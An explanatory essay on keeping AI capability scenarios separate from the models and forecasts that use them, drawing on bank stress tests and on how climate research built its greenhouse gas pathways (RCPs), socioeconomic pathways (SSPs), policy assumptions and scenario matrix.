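# Designing AI capability scenarios independently of the models that use them

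## What it means to keep scenarios separate from models and forecasts

An AI capability scenario describes how capable AI systems become and by when. In one scenario, for example, AI systems can by 2030 finish a five-day software job as cheaply and reliably as a person can today. Anyone estimating AI's effects on wages, economic growth or public safety needs such a description, because those effects depend on what the systems can do. Forecasters often supply their own privately, as one of many assumptions within a single estimate. The alternative is to write the scenario separately first, then give the same text and numbers to every economist and risk assessor who needs them. Climate researchers and bank supervisors already work this way, and some researchers have begun to do the same for AI.

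### The terms

A farmer planning for next summer might assume a dry June. That assumption is a scenario, a coherent description of how something could develop, used without claiming that it will happen. "There is a 20% chance of a dry June" is a forecast, a claim about what will happen. "If June is dry, the wheat crop will fall by a third" is a conditional forecast. It doesn't claim that June will be dry, so a wet June would not refute it. The spreadsheet that the farmer uses to turn rainfall into tonnes of wheat is a consuming model, a term for any model, expert panel or assessment that takes a scenario as input and works out its consequences. Rainfall is exogenous to the spreadsheet because the farmer enters it, while the harvest is endogenous because the spreadsheet calculates it.

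Economists use "exogenous" and "endogenous" in this sense. Ouliaris's *Economic Models* describes exogenous variables as inputs that a model does not need to explain, such as tax rates and the weather, and CORE Econ's *Technology and incentives* defines "endogenous" as "generated by the model". Whether a variable is exogenous or endogenous depends on the model. Global oil prices are an exogenous input in the World Bank's *Macrostructural models*, but a model of the oil market would have to calculate them. AI capability can likewise be either an input or a result, and much of what follows depends on which the modeller chooses.

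A scenario is harder to distinguish from a forecast than from a model, because the same numbers can be either a scenario or a forecast. In *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a "coherent, internally consistent, and plausible description" of a possible future. It uses "forecast" only for a projection that someone has labeled the most likely one.

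The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, applies this distinction every year when it tests whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* give quarterly values for 28 variables from early 2026 to early 2029. In the severely adverse scenario, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10% and share prices fall by about 58%. The Federal Reserve does not predict any of this. It also publishes a milder baseline scenario that stays close to the average of professional forecasts, and it says that this is not a Federal Reserve forecast either. It uses as assumptions nearly the same figures that the forecasters meant as predictions. Its supervisory models then combine the scenarios with data from each bank to project losses, revenues and capital for 32 banks (Federal Reserve, 2026). Those projections are conditional forecasts, and they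 do not change the scenario, in which unemployment peaks at 10% however badly the banks do.

Writing about AI often mixes scenarios with forecasts. *AI 2027*, a widely read story about the next few years of AI development, comes with numerical forecasts in its appendices. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, who co-wrote the story, the host asked how far the story illustrated those forecasts. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the AI's particular goal in the story, since any single guess about it was bound to be unlikely. A story with enough details like that one is very improbable as a whole, even if it is still good to plan around.

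### Three ways to arrange scenarios and models

A modeller can calculate the capability path (the level of AI capability at each date) and its consequences together. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does this with three linked modules. Investment in chips and research raises "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI automate a larger share of the tasks that people now do for pay. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to invest at each date to maximise consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. The capability path is therefore an output of *GATE*, along with growth, and not something the user enters. It changes whenever an economic assumption changes. For example, AI progress slows if it becomes more expensive to expand the stock of chips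 and factories quickly.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) describes DICE-AI, another model that calculates AI investment internally. Productivity growth and the division of income between labour and capital both affect AI investment in the model, so its builders had to calibrate the two effects separately to keep one from disturbing the other.

Integrated models of this sort can represent an economy that speeds up its own AI progress. But two teams using different integrated models will also have different AI futures, so when their growth figures differ, finding out why takes a lot of work.

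Another way is to run a model many times and pick scenarios from the output afterwards. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 were made this way. According to Cointe's *Scenarios*, a history of the subject, the writing team ended with 40 scenarios from six models and picked six as markers. The same could be done for AI with existing kinds of model. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published 40 sampled paths for the automation of AI research in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Most reach 99% automation by the early to mid 2030s. An editor could pick three and label them slow, middle and fast.

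Paths selected from a model's output carry that model's assumptions. METR set the growth of computing power by hand, at 2.6 times a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. All 40 paths share this assumption, so none of them includes a stall in chip supply in 2027. Three paths that look well spread on a chart may still share the assumption a risk assessor wanted to vary.

The remaining arrangement is to fix the scenarios first and use them as inputs to many models. Bank stress tests work this way, as did the Representative Concentration Pathways, four greenhouse gas paths that climate modellers shared. For AI, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave economists, AI professionals, experienced forecasters and members of the public the same three descriptions of what AI can do by 2030, and asked them to forecast growth and employment under each.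 They told participants that the descriptions covered capability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could still delay its use. Participants therefore had to judge for themselves how fast firms would adopt a capable system.

Keeping scenarios separate requires that no model using a capability path alter it once the designers have issued it. The designers can still use models to build the path. The Federal Reserve, for example, used a small macroeconomic model to find paths for output and inflation that fit its chosen rise in unemployment. The IPCC also notes that one model's calculated results can serve as scenarios for later studies.

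### Two economists

Suppose Anna forecasts economic growth of 3% in 2035 and Ben forecasts 7%. Both have thought hard about AI. Ben may expect better AI than Anna does, or he may expect the same AI to do more for the economy.

We can't tell from their two numbers. Suppose also that AI capability can follow only two paths. On the slow path AI remains a capable assistant, and on the fast path it can do most office work by 2032. Anna and Ben agree that growth would be 2% on the slow path. Ben gives the fast path a 50% chance and expects 12% growth on it, so his average is 7%. Anna could have reached 3% from at least two quite different sets of beliefs.

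| | Chance of fast path | Growth on slow path | Growth on fast path | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Anna, if she doubts AI progress | 10% | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Anna, if she doubts AI's effects | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |

To find out why Anna and Ben disagree, someone has to give both economists the same capability path and ask how much growth they expect on it. If Anna answers 12%, they agree about the economics and should discuss chips, algorithms and test results. If she answers 4%, better evidence about AI progress will not resolve their disagreement, and they need to discuss how quickly firms reorganise and which jobs hold back the rest of the economy.

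Anna and Ben may disagree about both the probability of the fast path and its effects. If Anna gives the fast path a 25% chance and expects 6% growth on it, her forecast is again 3%. Adopting only Ben's probability would raise it to 4%, and adopting only his view of the effects would raise it to 4.5%. Those separate increases add up to 2.5 points of the 4-point gap between their forecasts. The other 1.5 points appear only when she makes both changes, because a likelier fast path matters more when it brings more growth. So conditional questions can show where people disagree, but they do not always divide the disagreement neatly between probability and effects.

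Karger and colleagues point out that forecasts of AI's economic effects must predict both what AI will be able to do and how it will spread through the economy. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that experts mostly agree on the economic logic but disagree about whether very capable AI will arrive. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts under fixed scenarios and concluded that, for long-run outcomes, most of the disagreement is instead about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Testing either claim requires forecasts that assume the same capability path.

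A common path also has to be specific. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two people who both say "human-level AI by mid-century" may mean very different things, and a written scenario with dates and tasks removes that confusion. Some disagreement will remain. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training who use the same data and definitions often reach very different conclusions.

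### Putting the parts back together

Once the parts are separate, the law of total probability joins them again:

**P(outcome) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)**

P(scenario) is the probability that AI follows a given capability path. People who study AI progress estimate it by building tests of AI systems, surveying experts about future capabilities, or modeling when milestones will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, models when coding will be fully automated. P(outcome given scenario) is the probability of a given consequence if AI follows that path. Economists estimate it for growth or unemployment, security specialists for a cyberattack, and biology specialists for an engineered disease.

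In an invented example, AI forecasters give 50% to a slow scenario, 35% to a moderate one and 15% to a rapid one. Labour economists put the chance of unemployment above 10% in 2032 at 1%, 5% and 30% under those scenarios. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.5%, 1.75% and 4.5%, which add up to 6.75%. Two thirds of that total comes from the scenario that the AI forecasters think least likely. If they later double the rapid scenario to 30% and cut the slow one to 35%, the total rises to 11.1%, and the economists don't have to redo their estimates.

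The formula holds only if the scenarios do not overlap and together cover every possibility. A few short descriptions never do this literally, so Karger and colleagues asked which of their three scenarios a panel of experts would judge the best overall match to AI in 2030. Each description then stood for all the futures nearest to it. They also checked that each participant's scenario probabilities summed to one and that the conditional forecasts were consistent with the unconditional ones, and they contacted people whose answers failed these checks. The same rule combines averages, which is how Anna and Ben got their overall figures, but it does not work for medians. The overall median must still lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians.

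Not every use needs both terms. A bank supervisor can test whether a bank would survive 10% unemployment without estimating P(scenario), the probability that unemployment reaches 10%.

### What separation offers and what it may cost

The case for separation is mostly practical. Models that use the same scenario produce comparable results because they start from the same assumptions about AI. Teams can work in parallel, so economists do not have to wait for AI researchers to agree on dates. People who disagree can find out what they disagree about. A part that proves wrong can also be replaced without discarding the rest. For example, when the AI Futures Project changed its model in December 2025, it forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. That revision changes the probabilities of the scenarios but not a growth forecast that is conditional on one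 of them.

Separating scenarios from models also carries three risks, and the most serious is lost feedback. Income from AI pays for more chips, and AI systems can help build their successors, so a capability path fixed in advance may contradict the consequences users calculate from it. Second, a shared scenario set can look more neutral than it is, because somebody chose which futures to include. Cointe describes critics' worry that a small group of models has come to define the "possibility space" that policymakers see. Users then narrow the set further. Climate researchers often took one high-emission scenario from the IPCC's 1992 set as their baseline, despite explicit advice to use the full range. Third, scenarios become outdated, and this happens quickly with AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a set from August 2024 to April 2025, had to keep revising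 it for new developments, and eventually declared a cutoff date for its content.

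## How climate research fixed greenhouse gas pathways before running its models

Climate researchers used to develop scenarios in sequence, with each discipline waiting for the one before it. They changed the order in the late 2000s, largely because the process had become too slow. Since then, climate modellers have been able to start from agreed pathways for greenhouse gas concentrations before anyone has settled what kind of society would emit the gases.

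### The old sequence

The Special Report on Emissions Scenarios (SRES), published in 2000, contained the last IPCC scenarios made in the old sequential order. SRES began with storylines, short accounts of how the world might develop. In the storyline labelled A2, for example, regions develop independently and population keeps growing. Modelling teams turned each storyline into figures for population, income and energy use, and calculated greenhouse gas emissions from those. Climate modellers then used the emissions to work out temperature and rainfall. Specialists in farming, water or health had to wait for those results before they could estimate the damage.

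*The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment* (Moss, Edmonds and colleagues, *Nature*, 2010) describes how long this took. Work on the SRES began in 1997 and lasted about three years. The IPCC's 2001 assessment included the first climate results from the new scenarios, but its chapters on impacts still relied on scenarios from 1992. Fuller climate results and matching impact studies did not appear until the 2007 assessment, ten years after the work began.

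The IPCC's 2007 report assessed results from a new generation of climate models alongside impact studies, most of which had to use output from older models. Readers could not simply combine the latest temperature projections with the findings on harvests, because the two came from different climate models and sometimes from different emissions scenarios. According to Moss and colleagues, this made it harder to compare the costs and benefits of climate policy.

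The SRES assumed that governments would take no action against climate change, but policymakers increasingly wanted to see what such action would achieve. Climate modellers also needed more detailed data on pollution and land use than the SRES offered. In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios and left the work to researchers, who were free to reorganise it.

### Starting in the middle

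More than 150 researchers met in the Netherlands in September 2007 to work out a replacement for the old sequence. They called it the parallel process, and it starts halfway through that sequence.

1. Researchers choose a few levels of human influence on the climate for the year 2100, and decide whether each path should rise, level off or peak and fall.
2. For each level they pick one scenario that a modelling team has already published, and take from it the data that climate models need. These data are a Representative Concentration Pathway, or RCP.
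3. Climate modellers run their models on the RCPs. During the same years, other researchers look for combinations of population, technology and policy that could produce each path.
4. Impact researchers combine the climate results with the descriptions of society.

The researchers who look for those combinations use integrated assessment models, which calculate causes and consequences together, for example the economy, energy use and emissions. Under the old process they had to say where a given society would lead. Now they could take the destination as given and ask which societies might reach it. The answers were to come from many teams, and Moss and colleagues expected a very wide range of societies to fit each path. (This work later produced the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five descriptions of how societies could develop.)

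Fixing greenhouse gas pathways first saved climate modellers the years they had spent waiting for emissions scenarios. It helped impact researchers less, because they still needed both the climate results and a description of society to estimate harm. The harm from a flood, for example, depends on how many people live by the river and how rich they are.

Integrated assessment models had also produced the four published scenarios behind the RCPs, and those scenarios included assumptions about population and growth. The parallel process stopped passing those assumptions on to climate modelers, who received data on gases, particles and land use and did not need to know the size of the population behind the emissions.

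### Radiative forcing as the linking variable

A linking variable is the quantity that a scenario fixes and a consuming model takes as input. The RCP designers chose their paths by radiative forcing, which measures how much human activity has changed the balance between energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Forcing is expressed in watts per square metre (W/m²), usually relative to the pre-industrial atmosphere. Greenhouse gases trap heat and make forcing positive, while sulphate particles from burning coal reflect sunlight and offset part of this warming effect.

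For carbon dioxide (CO₂), climate scientists often use this approximation:

**forcing = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)**

C is the concentration of CO₂ in the air and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, about 278 parts per million (ppm). Because of the logarithm, every doubling of C adds the same amount, roughly 3.7 W/m². Researchers can also use the formula to express a mixture of gases as a "CO₂-equivalent", the CO₂ concentration that would have the same effect by itself. A CO₂-equivalent of 650 ppm gives 5.35 × ln(650/278), or about 4.5 W/m².

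Very different histories can lead to the same forcing. In the SRES storyline B1, the world shifts towards services and cleaner technology without any climate policy, and its forcing follows a path similar to RCP4.5. The scenario used to produce RCP4.5 assumes a strict climate policy, including a price on the carbon stored in forests. A climate model would give much the same warming for both, since CO₂ mixes throughout the atmosphere and traps heat in the same way whoever emitted it. Once modellers know the concentrations, data on emitters' incomes or carbon taxes add almost nothing to the temperature calculation.

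That made forcing a good place to split the sequence in two. The split also reduced the number of model runs. Complex climate models take a lot of computing time, and the weather naturally varies so much that two similar forcing paths may give indistinguishable results. Hundreds of emissions scenarios could therefore share a handful of forcing paths.

Researchers chose and named the pathways by their forcing in 2100, but a climate model needs more than that one number to run. It needs the concentration of each gas in each year, which is why the name includes the word "pathway". It also needs the locations of particle emissions, because particles fall out of the air within days or weeks and cool some regions more than others. Maps of farmland and forest are needed too, because the two reflect different amounts of sunlight. The RCP teams supplied particle emissions and land use on a half-degree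 grid of latitude and longitude.

Some of that extra material has little to do with forcing. For example, cropland expands in RCP2.6 because the team behind it relied on crops grown for fuel, while in RCP4.5 farmland shrinks and forests spread. If a climate model shows different weather over a region under the two paths, part of the difference may come from the two teams' assumptions about farming. All four teams also assumed that countries would clean up their air as they grew richer, so the RCPs are no use for studying a future in which the air stays dirty.

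### The four pathways

The table gives each path's forcing in 2100, its shape and its origin. For paths that peak or level off, the CO₂-equivalent figure is the value at the peak or plateau.

| Pathway | Forcing in 2100 | Shape | CO₂-equivalent | Model and institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCP2.6 | 2.6 W/m² | Peaks near 3 W/m², then falls | about 490 ppm | IMAGE, Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency |
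| RCP4.5 | 4.5 W/m² | Levels off | about 650 ppm | GCAM, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, United States |
| RCP6.0 | 6.0 W/m² | Levels off | about 850 ppm | AIM, National Institute for Environmental Studies, Japan |
| RCP8.5 | 8.5 W/m² | Still rising | above 1,370 ppm | MESSAGE, International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Austria |

The designers agreed on their selection criteria before choosing scenarios. The set had to be small and compatible with the whole range of published scenarios, with and without climate policy. The scenarios had to differ by roughly 2 W/m², enough for climate models to give distinguishable results. Each had to include data on land use and on every relevant gas and particle. The designers also wanted an even number of scenarios, because people given three or five tend to treat the middle one as the best estimate.

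Of 324 published scenarios, 32 met the criteria and came with data in the required format. Researchers made proposals at the 2007 meeting and invited modelling teams and users to review them. The lowest pathway was the hardest to choose. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had found only six scenarios that stayed below 3 W/m², and the two candidates ended at 2.6 and 2.9 W/m². A special panel examined both before 2.6 was chosen.

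Using published work made each path traceable and spared the designers from inventing their own futures. It also limited the set to what modellers had published by 2007. For CO₂ from energy and industry, RCP8.5 stood at the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so about a tenth of them went higher. This does not imply a 10% chance that emissions would go higher, because modellers often publish a scenario because it is extreme. The RCPs came without probabilities, and researchers later disputed whether RCP8.5 was plausible.

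Another limitation is that each path came from a different team, and the four teams had made different assumptions about society and technology. For this reason, Moss and colleagues warned against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other paths. The MESSAGE team had started from a revised version of A2, with high population growth and lower incomes in poorer countries, while the other three teams had chosen middling values. Although the four RCPs are comparable as inputs to a climate model, subtracting the damage under RCP4.5 from the damage under RCP8.5 would not isolate the benefit of climate policy, because the difference would also reflect a larger and poorer population.

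### Giving the pathways a common past

The four teams' models differed even in their emissions at the start of the century, because they counted different activities as sources and smoothed short-term changes differently. If a climate model had switched from historical data to an RCP, there would have been a small jump in the data, of a different size for each RCP.

Meinshausen, Smith and colleagues (2011) removed these jumps in a step known as harmonisation, described in *The RCP greenhouse gas concentrations and their extensions from 1765 to 2300*. They first assembled a single record of past concentrations from modern measurements, ice cores and air trapped in compacted snow. They then adjusted each team's emissions to match common figures for 2000 to 2005.

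For most gases, the adjustment was a multiplier that moved steadily to 1 by 2050, from which point the team's original numbers were used unchanged. If a team's figure for 2005 had to rise by 9%, for example, the multiplier was 1.09 in 2005, 1.06 in 2020, 1.03 in 2035 and 1 from 2050. The adjustments to total greenhouse gas emissions for 2005 ranged from a cut of 2.1% for RCP8.5 to an increase of 11.5% for RCP6.0. After 2050 they were below 0.3%.

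CO₂ from land use needed different treatment because net emissions are negative where growing forests absorb more carbon than clearing releases. Multiplying a negative number by more than 1 lowers it, and the aim was to raise it. Meinshausen and colleagues therefore added an offset in 2005 and reduced it to zero by 2030. For RCP6.0, this raised the starting figure from 1.3 to 4.4 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year.

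Estimates of emissions from land use were so uncertain that the team set the level for 2000 at the average of three of the RCP models, although one independent estimate was about a fifth higher. Harmonisation gave all four pathways the same past emissions, so that they differed only in their projections. The shared figures could still be wrong, and any error would affect all four pathways alike.

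### The carbon cycle inside the pathways

Integrated assessment models project emissions, while most climate models take concentrations as input. Converting emissions into concentrations depends on the carbon cycle, the exchange of carbon between air, land and sea. Plants and oceans absorb a large part of the CO₂ that people emit, but they absorb a smaller share as the world warms. Calculating the concentration in 2080 therefore requires an assumption about how much the world will have warmed by then.

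At this point the separation is incomplete. The RCPs are inputs for calculating climate change, and they already contain an estimate of climate change.

The four teams had each made their own conversion with a simple climate model called MAGICC, but between them they used three different versions, one with a different carbon cycle attached. Meinshausen and colleagues used one version for all four, MAGICC6, which runs quickly and can imitate more complex models. They set its carbon cycle to imitate the Bern-CC model, whose results lay near the middle of the range. For temperature, they imitated 19 complex climate models and tuned MAGICC6 to the median. They also fixed its climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO₂, at 3°C, compared with a range of 1.9°C to 5.7°C among the 19 models.

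A climate model with a sensitivity of 4.5°C warms faster under RCP8.5 than MAGICC6 did. With that much warming, the land and oceans would probably absorb less carbon, and the CO₂ concentration would rise further. But RCP8.5 fixes the concentration, so the model's atmosphere doesn't gain this extra CO₂ or any carbon the model releases from thawing permafrost.

Model runs that start from fixed concentrations leave out uncertainty about the carbon cycle and its response to warming, so they understate how uncertain the warming from a given path of emissions is. In 2001 the IPCC projected between 540 and 970 ppm of CO₂ in 2100 across six SRES scenarios. Including the carbon cycle uncertainty widened the range to between 490 and 1,260 ppm.

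Meinshausen and colleagues deliberately left the study of uncertainty to later work because they wanted one reference path that every climate modeller could share.

Modellers also found a way to recover some of what they had left out. Earth system models are climate models with a carbon cycle of their own. When one of them runs on a fixed concentration path, its modellers can work backwards to the emissions that would have produced it:

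**emissions = carbon added to the air + carbon absorbed by land and oceans**

Suppose the path requires the air to gain 5 billion tonnes of carbon in a certain year. If land and oceans absorb 4 billion tonnes in one model, people can emit 9 billion. If they absorb only 3 billion in another, people can emit 8 billion. Differences in how the models represent the carbon cycle therefore lead to differences in how much people may emit. Some groups also ran their Earth system models directly on emissions, which let the concentration respond to warming again.

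### One set of experiments for every model

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international programme in which climate modelling groups run the same experiments and compare results. "Coupled" refers to models that join the atmosphere to the ocean. The fifth phase, CMIP5, used the RCPs and supplied much of the climate modelling for the IPCC assessment of 2013 and 2014. Because every group used the same greenhouse gas concentrations, any difference in warming between their RCP4.5 runs had to come from the models or from natural variation within the runs.

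The project used only RCP4.5 for projections up to 2035, because the four paths barely differ in forcing before then. Groups could use the computing time they saved for finer geographical detail and for repeated runs to estimate how often extreme weather occurs.

Other runs went as far as 2300, to follow slow changes in the oceans and ice. The economy is very hard to predict that far ahead, so Meinshausen and colleagues extended the pathways by simple rules, with no explicit assumptions about population or growth. They called the extensions "what-if" thought experiments. In RCP2.6, for example, emissions stay constant after 2100, with CO₂ emissions below zero, and the CO₂ concentration falls to 360 ppm by 2300.

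CMIP also includes experiments that are not meant to be plausible. In one, modellers let the simulated climate settle at its pre-industrial state, with CO₂ at about 285 ppm. They then abruptly quadruple the concentration and hold it there for 150 years. In another, CO₂ rises by 1% a year and doubles after 70 years. The idea goes back to the earliest climate models, whose users doubled or quadrupled CO₂ to see what happened.

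Climate researchers also run experiments that quadruple CO₂ and leave everything else alone, because an RCP changes too many things at once. Suppose two models both warm by 4°C by 2100 under RCP8.5. One may respond strongly to both CO₂ and the cooling effect of particles in the air, while the other responds weakly to both. Their agreement would then be a coincidence, and it would disappear under a path with cleaner air. Quadrupling CO₂ alone shows how each model responds to CO₂, and the increase is big enough for the resulting warming to stand out clearly from natural variation.

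Quadrupling CO₂ in a model also gives an estimate of the model's climate sensitivity. By the formula above, it produces a forcing of about 7.4 W/m². At first the planet takes in that much more energy than it loses. As it warms it gives off more heat, and the imbalance shrinks. If the imbalance falls by 1.2 W/m² for each degree of warming, it will reach zero at 7.4 / 1.2, or about 6.2°C. Doubling CO₂ produces half the forcing, so the model's sensitivity is about 3.1°C. Modellers can read this off a chart of imbalance against temperature without running the model for the many centuries that the ocean takes to finish warming. The estimate is approximate because the points don't always fall on a straight line.

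A sudden quadrupling of CO₂ is too implausible to count as a scenario in the IPCC's sense, so most of the arguments about the RCPs don't apply to it. Nobody needs to decide whether it is likely, which literature it represents or what kind of society would cause it. New emissions data don't make it obsolete either, so modellers can repeat it with each generation of models and see whether the simulated response to CO₂ has changed.

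## How climate research separated social conditions and policy from warming

To estimate harm, impact researchers needed descriptions of society to use with the RCPs. Climate researchers wrote five, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), and kept them separate from the RCPs. They also made climate policy a separate part. Ebi (2013), in *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research*, describes the new parts as a toolkit that researchers use to build their own scenarios.

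### Five societies

The designers sorted societies by how hard it would be for them to cut emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). Four of the SSPs cover the four combinations of easier and harder, and SSP2 is in the middle. The populations in the table are rounded figures from *Depopulation and aging*, a study of Croatia's resilience to climate change.

| Pathway | Society | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Population in 2100 |
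|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Inequality falls and people use less energy and material | Easier | Easier | 7 billion |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Past trends continue, unevenly | Moderate | Moderate | 9 billion |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Nationalism returns, and countries invest less in education and technology | Harder | Harder | 13 billion |
| SSP4, Inequality | A well-connected elite pulls away from a poor majority | Easier | Harder | 9 billion |
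| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Economies grow fast on coal, oil and gas, with good schools and health care | Harder | Easier | 7 billion |

SSP4 and SSP5 show why the designers needed two axes, since neither fits on a single scale from good to bad. People in SSP5 are rich and well educated, so they can pay for sea walls and cooling, but their economy depends on fossil fuels. In SSP4 the high-tech sectors develop low-carbon energy, while the poor majority has little money to protect itself from floods or heat.

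*The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications* (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017) describes how narratives were turned into numerical projections. Teams of experts wrote the narratives and converted them into tables of qualitative assumptions, such as fast or slow technological change. Specialists then projected population, urbanisation and gross domestic product (GDP) for each country. They used the same education figures in the population and GDP projections, which helped keep the two consistent.

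According to IIASA, the Austrian institute that hosts the SSP database, each SSP has one projection of population and one of urbanisation but three of GDP, each from a different team. The teams agreed on what drives growth in each SSP but got different results because they used different methods. IIASA recommends using all three GDP projections in a study. For users who can manage only one, it suggests the version from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but warns that this is not a central estimate.

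Finally, six teams used integrated assessment models to work out the energy use, land use and emissions that would follow. Without new climate policy, annual CO₂ emissions in 2100 ranged from about 25 billion tonnes to more than 120 billion. For each SSP, the researchers chose one model's result as the marker, for use by others who could not analyse all the results. Researchers can see how much the social assumptions matter by running one model on several SSPs, and how much the choice of model matters by running several models on one SSP. Only three models covered SSP4, compared with six for SSP1, so a narrow range of results for SSP4 might only reflect the smaller number of models.

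### Why the SSPs contain no climate policy

The SSPs leave out both policies aimed at climate change and the damage that climate change would do, which makes them useful as a baseline. Researchers estimate the effect of a carbon tax by comparing a world that has the tax with the same world without it, so the baseline can't already include one. Likewise, an economist who subtracts crop losses from a GDP projection would count them twice if the projection already included them.

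Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) leave out climate policy but include other policies. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues, 2014) proposes that a policy belongs in an SSP if a government without any climate policy would still adopt it at the same strictness. Schools and health services meet this test, but a tax on greenhouse gases does not. Some policies have to be split. If a government requires a certain share of renewable electricity for energy security, that requirement belongs in the SSP. If it later raises the share to cut emissions, only the increase counts as climate policy.

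Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the test is sometimes inconclusive. A country may prepare better for floods because of the floods it already has or because it expects worse ones. Policies already in force also pose a problem. Europe was charging many companies for their emissions before anyone wrote the SSPs, so a baseline without that charge would have been wrong from the start. Riahi and colleagues therefore kept existing climate policies in their baselines and left out only new ones.

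Researchers describe climate policy in a separate document, called a shared policy assumption (SPA). It covers a policy's goals, the measures used to reach them and the obstacles. In one illustrative SPA, countries cooperate early and put a price on carbon from all energy use and from land. In another, they cooperate little and late, and the carbon price applies only to electricity and industry.

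A set of shared climate policy assumptions (SPA) with an emissions target would overlap with the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), since limiting radiative forcing to 2.6 W/m² is itself a target. Kriegler and colleagues therefore define a "reduced" SPA that leaves out the global target and keeps the other policy assumptions. A researcher can then hold the target fixed and change only how countries try to reach it.

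### The scenario matrix

Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2014), in a companion paper under the same main title, proposed a scenario matrix for planning new scenarios and classifying old ones. Its rows are forcing levels and its columns are SSPs, so each cell combines an amount of climate change with a kind of society. The lowest forcing level in the table below, 1.9 W/m², was added later and matches the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

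| Forcing in 2100 | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP3 | SSP4 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 W/m² | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached | open |
| 6.0 W/m² | open | open | open | open | open |
| 4.5 W/m² | open | open | open | open | open |
| 2.6 W/m² | open | open | not reached | open | open |
| 1.9 W/m² | open | open | not reached | open | open |

"Not reached" marks combinations that several modelling teams could not produce, according to *Achievements and needs for the climate change scenario framework* (O'Neill, Carter and colleagues, 2020). "Open" means only that the review does not single out the cell. SPAs add a third dimension, because countries can reach the same cell through different policies.

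A hydrologist might use the cell where SSP2 meets 4.5 W/m² to estimate how many people in a river basin will be short of water in 2080. For the row, the GCAM team in the United States supplied the greenhouse gas pathway, and climate modelling groups used it to project temperature and rainfall. For the column, IIASA and the National Center for Atmospheric Research in the United States supplied population and urban growth, the OECD supplied GDP, and the MESSAGE-GLOBIOM team at IIASA supplied the marker scenario for energy use and emissions without new policy. Those emissions would lead to more than 4.5 W/m², so the team adds an SPA, such as a carbon price that spreads from region to region, and tightens it until the forcing falls to that level. The hydrologist supplies only the river model and feeds it the rainfall and population projections.

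In this cell, the rainfall and population projections come from different sources. The GCAM team produced RCP4.5 with its own population figures, years before SSP2 existed, but O'Neill and colleagues consider the combination legitimate because different societies could produce the same forcing path. More recent climate model runs start from emissions calculated for the SSPs.

*Water quality management could halve future water scarcity cost-effectively*, a study of China's Pearl River Basin, used three cells of the matrix for 2050: SSP2 with RCP2.6, SSP2 with RCP8.5, and SSP5 with RCP8.5. The first two share a column, so they assume the same society and a difference in water scarcity between them comes from the climate. The last two share a row, so they assume the same climate and a difference comes from the society. Comparing the first with the last would mix the two causes.

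Some comparisons along a row have found large effects from social conditions. *Future socioeconomic conditions may have a larger impact than climate change*, a study of the Baltic Sea, kept RCP8.5 fixed, varied the SSP, and found that the choice of SSP may change the amount of nutrients reaching the sea more than climate change does. O'Neill and colleagues cite an analysis of people exposed to several climate risks at once, such as risks to water, energy and land. Exposure roughly doubled between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and doubled again at 3°C. Among people vulnerable to poverty, it was 8 to 32 times as high in SSP3 as in SSP1.

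The lower rows have less warming but also stricter climate policy, so comparing cells in the same column measures the effects of both. If farmers grow fuel crops to replace oil, for example, food may become more expensive. The difference in hunger between RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 under SSP2 would then include harm caused by the policy as well as harm avoided by it. A researcher who wants the effect of warming alone has to keep land use the same in both cells.

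### The cells that models could not reach

The matrix lets anyone combine any row with any column, but some combinations make no sense. Only the SSP5 society burns enough fossil fuel to reach 8.5 W/m². The other four fall short even if they have no climate policy. No team reached 2.6 or 1.9 W/m² under SSP3, where a large population, slow technological progress and hostile governments are all obstacles.

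Riahi and colleagues found that the carbon price needed to reach 2.6 W/m² varied about threefold between the SSP markers. This range understates how much social conditions matter because it leaves out the hardest cases, where a model cannot reach the target and so gives no price.

"Not reached" is a result from models and doesn't show that a target is impossible. The result depends on the technologies in each model and on the SPA paired with the society. The pairing matters a great deal for SSP3. Governments that barely trade with one another are unlikely to set up a global carbon market, so the modellers gave SSP3 a fragmented policy, and Kriegler and colleagues note that fragmented policy can by itself make a low target unreachable. Someone could give SSP3 a global carbon price and perhaps reach a lower target, but the scenario would no longer describe a world of regional rivalry.

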